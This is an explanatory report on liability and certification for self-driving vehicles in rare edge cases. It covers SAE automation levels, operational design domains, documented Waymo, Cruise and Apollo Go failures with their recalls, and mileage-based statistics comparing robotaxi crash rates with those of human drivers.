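# Liability and Certification of Self-Driving Vehicles in Rare Situations

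## What is a rare edge case, and who could answer for a crash in one?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that do all the driving, at least within set conditions, without human supervision. Two sets of rules, both developed around human drivers, apply to these vehicles. Safety rules determine whether a vehicle may go on the road, and liability rules determine who pays when it hurts someone.

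An edge case is a situation that is rare for one vehicle, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, for which the developer may not have designed or tested the system. Examples are a traffic signal without power and a freeway ramp that a road crew has closed. A large fleet meets such situations far more often than a single driver does. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about once in a thousand years, and can reasonably call it a freak event. A fleet that covers two million miles a week would meet it every five weeks on average, so the company that runs the fleet has to plan for it.

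### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most discussion of responsibility starts from the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale sorts driving features by who does which part of the driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists a newer 2026 version among the topics of a UN working group. The levels in the 2021 edition are as follows.

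| Level | Who drives | Who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human |
| 1 | The human, while the system either steers or controls speed | The human |
| 2 | The human, who watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | The human |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | The human, usually after an alert |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
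| 5 | The system, wherever a typical human could drive | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 only assist a human driver, who must watch the road and stays responsible for the driving. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADSs).

For rare situations, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most. SAE International accepts that a Level 2 feature will fail to recognise some events, so it requires the driver to supervise the feature and handle edge cases. A driver who stops paying attention is neglecting that role but still holds it. At Level 4, nobody in the car has that role. The system must either handle the situation or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

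The distance a car can cover without help does not show whether its system is driver assistance or self-driving. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is bringing a point-to-point driving system to selected California cities in December 2026, but it is still driver assistance.

Liability is especially awkward to assign at Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat is free to look away until the system asks them to take over. The system might do this when emergency crews are sending traffic off a freeway after a serious crash, and the person then becomes the driver. If the alert comes too late or the person does not respond, both the manufacturer and the person may face claims, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. The firm adds that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason.

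SAE International's levels of driving automation do not bind a court. SAE calls them "technical rather than legal", and manufacturers assign the levels to their own features.

### The operational design domain

Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive. SAE International gives one example of a feature designed only for freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The manufacturer sets these limits, and may base them on what the technology can do or on business considerations such as revenue and risk.

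The ODD divides rare situations into those the manufacturer committed to handling and those it did not. If snow is outside its ODD, an ADS must detect the change in conditions and respond, because Level 3 and 4 features must enforce their own limits, but it does not have to drive well in snow. The boundary can be imprecise. In another of SAE's examples, a system that needs visible lane lines continues through a short faded stretch using its map and the car ahead, then hands over to the human if the lines are missing for longer. Somebody had to decide how long the system could continue without visible lines, and lawyers will argue about that decision after a crash.

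Unforeseen conditions inside the ODD are a harder problem. An ODD described as "city streets, dry weather, under 35 mph" includes a street with a mattress on it, even if nobody considered that case. A slide in *Narrowing down edge cases* (Antona Makoshi, 2021) quotes the safety engineer Bernhard Kaiser on conditions that belong to the real ODD but appear in neither the specification nor the tests. These conditions are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the design, testing and correction.

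### Three kinds of edge case

Engineers have no agreed definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found neither a common meaning nor a numerical threshold for "rare". It builds on a definition by the safety researcher Philip Koopman and others, which covers situations that are rare but will come up often enough across a full fleet to need specific design attention. Some bodies, including the British standards body BSI in *Edge case* (2022), use "edge case" only for one extreme value, such as very poor visibility, and call a rare mixture of conditions a "corner case". Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

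Lawyers can more usefully sort edge cases by what the manufacturer knew or could have known. This gives three kinds: known but infrequent events, odd combinations of ordinary conditions, and events nobody had thought of.

An engineer can list known but infrequent events in advance. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), notes from a European research network, mentions a unique road sign and an unexpected kind of animal on a highway. A dark traffic signal is another example. Traffic signals are known to lose power, so foreseeability is easy to show, and the dispute is then over what the manufacturer did about it. The manufacturer could have designed the system to treat the junction as a four-way stop, excluded such junctions from the ODD, or judged the risk small enough to accept.

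Someone still has to decide which situations count as "foreseeable". Antona Makoshi argues that clear definitions of what is reasonably foreseeable and socially acceptable would focus attention on the edge cases that matter most. The slides show the 99th, 99.7th and 99.999th percentiles of traffic measurements such as distance, relative speed and sideways speed. If a regulator chose one of those percentiles as the limit, a manufacturer would know which behaviour by other drivers it had to prepare for. That choice depends on how much risk the public should bear, which can't be determined from measurements alone.

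Odd combinations are harder, because each condition is familiar on its own. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. An early version of the definition in BSI's *Corner case* (2020) described values that are each within the system's capabilities and become a problem only together. A manufacturer may have tested rain, curves and braking separately, with a pass every time, but never tested them together. It could not have tested every combination, because twenty conditions that are each either present or absent already make more than a million. So the legal question is mostly whether the manufacturer tested this combination and, if not, whether it had a sensible method for choosing the ones it did test.

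Other edge cases are events nobody had thought of. Some are new. Rahmani and colleagues repeat the example of electric scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets but soon stopped being rare. Others had happened before, but the people who wrote the tests did not know about them. In these cases, the question is whether the manufacturer could have known about the event at the time.

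A methodical search can shrink this group. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, pairs words such as "unsecured", "illegal" or "exploding" with terms from a structured road vocabulary, such as "cargo" or "manhole", and then looks for real footage of each combination. The search confirmed, for example, that manholes do explode. The catalogue now has more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over a thousand recordings. Czarnecki still holds that nobody can anticipate every hazard, and proposes that designers cover broad categories and test representative cases from each.

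An event can move from one group to another over time. Under the definition in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. That definition suits research but is too generous for law, since a system can train on an example and still handle the next one badly. It is right, though, that a case's status can change. After the first crash of a given type, the company involved can hardly call the second one unforeseeable, and its competitors may struggle to as well.

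The groups also differ from system to system. Participants in a workshop summarised by Connected Automated Driving (2021) pointed out that an edge case depends on design choices such as sensor placement, so a situation that defeats one vehicle may be routine for another. An injured person could support a claim against a manufacturer by showing that a rival's car handles the same situation. The manufacturer could reply that the rival's car fails in other situations.

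### The parties

When a human driver causes an ordinary crash, the injured person usually has one obvious party to sue, but when a crash involves an automated driving system (ADS), they have at least eight to consider.

- The vehicle maker builds the car, with its brakes, steering and other equipment.
- The ADS developer writes the driving software and sets its ODD. It may be the same company as the vehicle maker, and "manufacturer" can mean either.
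- The operator runs the vehicles in service and decides where and when they drive. It can keep them away from a flooded district, for instance.
- Remote staff advise or direct a driverless vehicle that is unsure what to do. In one of SAE International's examples, a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object in the lane as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.
- The occupant may be a driver, a person on standby or a passenger, depending on the level.
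- Other road users create many of the odd situations and may share the blame for the outcome.
- The road owner is the public body or company responsible for the road, its signs, its signals and its work zones. A manufacturer can write good lane markings into an ODD, but only the road owner can paint them.
- The insurer often pays the injured person first and then tries to recover the money from another party.

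Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Incidents* (2018), a law firm's note from the early years of the field, describes a scenario that involves most of this list. A rental company hires out an SUV with a mode called "Advanced Autopilot" and fits a screen that plays films. The manufacturer has switched off automatic emergency braking in that mode, because the car would otherwise brake unnecessarily, and relies instead on a visual cue to the driver. The driver is watching a film and misses the cue, and the car kills a pedestrian on a crossing.

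The manufacturer could face claims over the disabled brake and the name of the feature, and the rental company could face claims over the screen. The sensor suppliers have a solid defence because their parts worked. The lawyers add that this defence would weaken if poor lighting or unusual weather had hidden the pedestrian from the sensors, so an edge case would add defendants that the ordinary crash leaves out. Because the driver was supposed to pay attention, the feature counts as driver assistance, and ordinary motor insurance would probably cover the loss. If the car had no driver, most of the parties who could be liable would be companies.

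Some officials would start from people's duties instead of looking for a driver. Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of South Korea's road traffic authority, told a seminar in August 2026 that investigators should ask who held which role, power and duty, and whether they fulfilled it. *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* (Seol, 2026) reports that his list of parties to examine also included safety managers and the firms that maintain the sensors.

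### Rules before a crash and rules after it

The law can control a vehicle in three main ways before it carries anyone. Under self-certification, which the US uses, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator acts afterwards. For example, Bode (2026), in *robotaxis*, described US regulators investigating Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026, when the cars were already on the streets of Austin. Under type approval, which European countries and Japan use, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. A permit allows a company to test or run vehicles only in a particular place, often with conditions, and the authority can withdraw it.

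In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a draft regulation that would give type approval for ADSs a common international text. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's parties six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do so.

After a crash, other rules apply:

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it and so caused damage.
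- Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm from a defective product. The defect may lie in the design, in the making of one particular unit, or in missing warnings, such as a failure to explain the limits of the ODD.
- Strict liability is liability without fault: the injured person need not prove carelessness. Some legal systems apply it to defective products, and some to whoever keeps a vehicle.
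- Compulsory insurance obliges the owner or operator to hold cover, so that money exists to pay the injured. Several US states demand higher cover from companies with self-driving cars, as Greenberg Traurig notes.
- A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect across a fleet, often by a software update. It compensates nobody, but it can stop the same failure from happening again.

Rare situations cause problems for both sets of rules, for related reasons. An authority can test a vehicle only against situations that somebody has described. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, compared this testing to checking a vaccine for side effects, because the authority must approve a car for every situation in its ODD, including very rare ones that may not be foreseeable and that test drives will seldom reveal. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*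 (2026), the drafters of the UN rules responded by relying less on pass/fail tests and more on the company's processes for managing hazards, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and monitoring after deployment.

A court considers the same situation after it has happened, when there is a date, a place and probably a video, and anyone can describe it. Negligence claims, and many claims about defective design, then depend largely on whether the manufacturer could have described the situation beforehand. Hindsight favours the injured person, because almost any event looks foreseeable once it is on film. Better lists of hazards also help the injured person. A catalogue like Czarnecki's gives regulators more situations to specify and manufacturers more to test, and it makes it harder for a manufacturer to call any listed situation unforeseeable.

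## Which unusual situations have driverless cars handled badly?

Most of the well-documented failures of driverless cars happened in situations familiar to human drivers, such as closed lanes, stopped school buses, floods and dark traffic signals. Most of the record concerns Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent Alphabet. This is partly because Waymo is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the US, and partly because US manufacturers must file public recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo writes its own reports, so they cover the events it knew about and linked to a defect.

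### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway work zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to identify closures.

Despite the improvement, on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote the next day that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

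Waymo told NHTSA that its software may have either failed to recognise the work zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the second explanation is right, a car can detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human. The 13 entries are a minimum, because the company also took "other events" into account. It listed no collisions.

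Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software that recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) dates the return in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to 30 July, so the June restart was probably limited.

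The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That makes 11 in about five and a half weeks, against 13 in a similar period in spring. The two counts cannot be compared as rates, because the cars may have driven very different distances on freeways, but the autumn incidents show that the June recall had not solved the problem.

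Two incidents in early November led the state to intervene. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car moved to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them, and briefly went onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

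On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from carrying the public or testing driverless cars on freeways (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply.

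Waymo then announced a new recall on 20 November, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November Waymo had no final fix and was keeping driverless cars off freeways as an interim remedy. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and Potter reports that it has given no timetable.

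By November, closed freeway lanes were a foreseeable problem for Waymo. The company had already described the situation to a regulator, identified causes and installed a fix, but its cars still drove into closed lanes.

### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again too early. When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must generally stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back, because children may be crossing.

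Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus because of an interaction between two parts of the software. One was an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it worked. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved to clear the path.

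Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the correction. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo also said that the sensors for detecting pedestrians had worked throughout. It said its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall.

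Other sources counted more events than Waymo did. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to NHTSA about 19 incidents. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* cites CBS News for totals of 20 in Austin and at least six in Atlanta. These totals need not conflict with Waymo's, because the company counted only citations that it linked to one fault. NHTSA also used a broad definition in a request for information from Waymo, which included passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

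NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, said it was looking into an illegal pass that happened in January, after the software fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895.

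The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that, according to the agency, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo cars therefore kept passing stopped school buses after the repair, whether because of the original fault or another one. The fix may still have made illegal passes less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the query, so even a lower rate could have produced most of the total.

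### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected such water. After reviewing similar scenarios, it recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event. The sensors had detected the water, so the failure was in how the system responded.

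As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the system's operational design domain (ODD). From the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction depends on someone predicting where roads will flood. In May, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA described the permanent remedy as still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

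### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that it had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it proceeds. By the company's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that staff could not keep up, and the cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo then began to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would need confirmation less often.

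A test of one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would probably have gone well, because the failure appeared only when hundreds of cars depended on the same group of people at the same time. Human drivers may be slow or careless in a power cut, but they do not all depend on one group for answers.

### Police officers and emergency crews

Driverless cars have also got in the way of police officers, firefighters and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix this and called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move driverless cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*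 (2026) adds that he planned to meet developers about the problem within weeks.

Waymo's second recall of November 2026 was issued because its cars could fail to stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. It also covered 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the notice.

New California rules require driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic order that requires a company to direct its cars out of an area, or keep them away from it, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that fails to comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

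The harm from this kind of obstruction is hard to count because delaying an ambulance does not produce a crash report, even if the patient suffers for it.

### Cruise and the injured pedestrian

The best-known injury case concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

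The car then moved again because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at around 7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump but dangerous when the system has not located the injured person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

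Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on a video of the whole event instead of describing it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody described the missing part. The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

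On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the vehicles' safety and the misleading account. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

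The human driver caused the first impact, and perhaps no car could have avoided the second. But Cruise could control how its car behaved after stopping and what its staff told the authorities.

### Objects that the software misjudged

Some older Waymo recalls followed collisions with objects. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, across a turning lane and a traffic lane, and the software mispredicted the pickup's path. The second crash shows that, unlike a group of human drivers, every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake until the company changes the software.

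In 2024 Waymo issued another recall after one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. A later recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles and followed low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.

### Two cases in China

The best-known cases outside the US involve Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In August 2025, one of its cars drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. Local people helped her climb out, and she was unhurt.

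At the end of March 2026, at least a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, some of them on fast elevated roads with passengers inside. The police attributed the stoppage to a system malfunction and reported no injuries. The evidence for both cases is thinner than for the American ones because it consists mostly of press reports and short official statements.

### Which kind of edge case was each one?

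Few of these situations were unusual for a human driver. The table sorts them into the three kinds described earlier.

| Case | Kind of edge case | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Known but infrequent | No collisions or injuries |
| Stopped school buses, from 2025 | Known but infrequent | No collisions linked to the recalled fault |
| Flooded road in San Antonio, 2026 | Known but infrequent | Nobody hurt, car empty |
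| Police and emergency crews, 2026 | Known but infrequent | Obstruction |
| Construction pit in Chongqing, 2025 | Known but infrequent | Passenger unhurt |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Odd combination: a known event at hundreds of junctions at once | Blocked streets |
| Towed pickup in Phoenix, 2023 | Odd combination | Damaged vehicles |
| Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023 | Odd combination | Serious injury |
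| Stopped fleet in Wuhan, 2026 | None: the fault was in the system | Blocked roads, stranded passengers |

None of the cases was clearly an event that nobody had thought of. The Cruise crash comes closest, but crash investigators have long known that a pedestrian can be hit twice or trapped under a car. The record may undercount such events, because a recall requires a defect that someone can describe, and a very strange event may appear only as a single unexplained crash.

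The known events were unusual mainly for the driving software. Learner drivers study school buses, closed lanes and police hand signals before they take a test. Companies do not publish everything they train and test on, so outsiders have to infer the gaps from events on the road. For example, the August 2025 release reached the whole Waymo fleet with a fault in how the cars waited for school buses. The fault involved an ordinary bus and a rare combination inside the software. It was not stopped before release, so the checks either did not include the right kind of wait or did not catch the car starting too early.

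In its defence, a company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen that its cars would encounter a school bus, but it may be able to argue that a reasonable engineer would have missed the way two software features interacted.

Of the cases in the table, only the Cruise crash injured anyone. In a case not in the table, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. A child running into the road is one of the best-known hazards in driving, so this case tests the system's performance in a familiar emergency.

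The lack of injuries in the other cases is only weak evidence that the cars behaved safely. When a car enters a work zone at speed, whether it hits anyone depends largely on where the workers are standing. The California DMV and Waymo both acted without waiting for a collision. Waymo recalled its fleet because of an incident involving one empty car in a flood.

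## How much can miles driven prove about rare events?

A record without deaths or serious crashes becomes stronger evidence of safety as the miles add up, and fairly simple statistics can be used to calculate how much stronger. By mid-2026, Waymo had driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Miles driven are the wrong measure for some rare events.

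### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a fatal crash in every mile, and one mile does not affect the next. The chance of completing one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − p, so the chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − p)^n.

A fleet that has driven n miles without a death may be safe, or it may have been lucky. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have required luck with a chance below 5%. The highest value left is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves this equation:

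(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. This is weak evidence of safety, because the rate for all US traffic is only about 1 per 100 million miles.

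In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

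The 275 million miles only show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes many more miles because the two rates are similar. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 5 billion miles to show the difference with 95% confidence. Even then, it would have only a 50% chance of succeeding, because a few unlucky crashes could hide the improvement. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles.

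### The same sum in 2026

The human death rate has changed since then. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At 1.02, the distance that must be driven without a death rises to 294 million miles, and the distance needed to show a 20% improvement to about 12 billion.

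Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 294 million in August.

The rule of three no longer applies to Waymo, however, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital. CBS News's *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) cites police as saying that a man in Dallas died in August 2026, after the mileage count ended, when a car knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Waymo may have done nothing wrong in either case, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair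 comparison has to include these too.

If deaths have occurred, a larger number replaces the 3 in the formula. This number comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised the mileage estimates of RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The table below shows the exact Poisson results for zero to three deaths.

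| Deaths | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million miles) | Miles needed for an upper bound of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million |

With even one death, Waymo's mileage to June 2026 is too low to show that its death rate is below the national rate. The company agrees that it has not driven enough to test its death rate separately.

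The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It includes rural highways, where Waymo does not drive. It also divides total deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a death in a crash between a Waymo car and another vehicle is counted against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo points out that the average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so mixing the two measures makes human drivers look safer than they are.

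The estimates in the billions of miles apply to small improvements over human drivers. A much larger improvement could be shown in fewer miles. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the national one would have about an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in 617 million miles, few enough to show that its rate is lower. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in early 2028.

### Events that a fleet has not met yet

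A company may not know that a particular edge case exists until one of its cars encounters it. If an event happens once in 50 million miles on average, a company would expect to see it twice in 100 million miles of testing. Under the Poisson distribution, however, there is an e^-2, or about 14%, chance that the company won't see it at all in those miles. Once its fleet is driving 4 million miles a week, its cars will encounter the event about every 12 weeks on average.

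There are many such events. If there were 100 kinds, each as rare as this one, the company would have missed about 14 of them during testing. Its fleet would then meet one of those 14 about once a week.

A company can use its own records to estimate the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind it hasn't seen before. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 unusual events and sorted them by kind, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then about 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

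If we removed one event from the log at random and pretended it had not happened yet, it would be new to the company only if it was one of the 40 events that are the only recorded example of their kind. The chance of that is 4%. The next real event has nearly the same chance of being new, so if the fleet logs 50 unusual events a week, about two will be of a kind the company has never recorded.

The estimate depends on how the company sorts its log. More kinds of event will appear only once if mattresses, ladders and sofas are counted separately than if they are grouped as "object in the road". A regulator using this figure would have to set the categories itself, because a company could improve its result by merging them. The method also assumes that future events will come from the same mix as past ones, and it does not measure how dangerous the new events will be.

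### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries happen often enough to count. The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

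| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table are Poisson intervals based on the number of Waymo crashes, which was about 183 with any injury, 80 with an airbag deployment and 3 with a serious injury or death. They leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

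Waymo researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's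 crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

IIHS still relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. No other US company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla, and Waymo's results are not evidence about those companies' cars.

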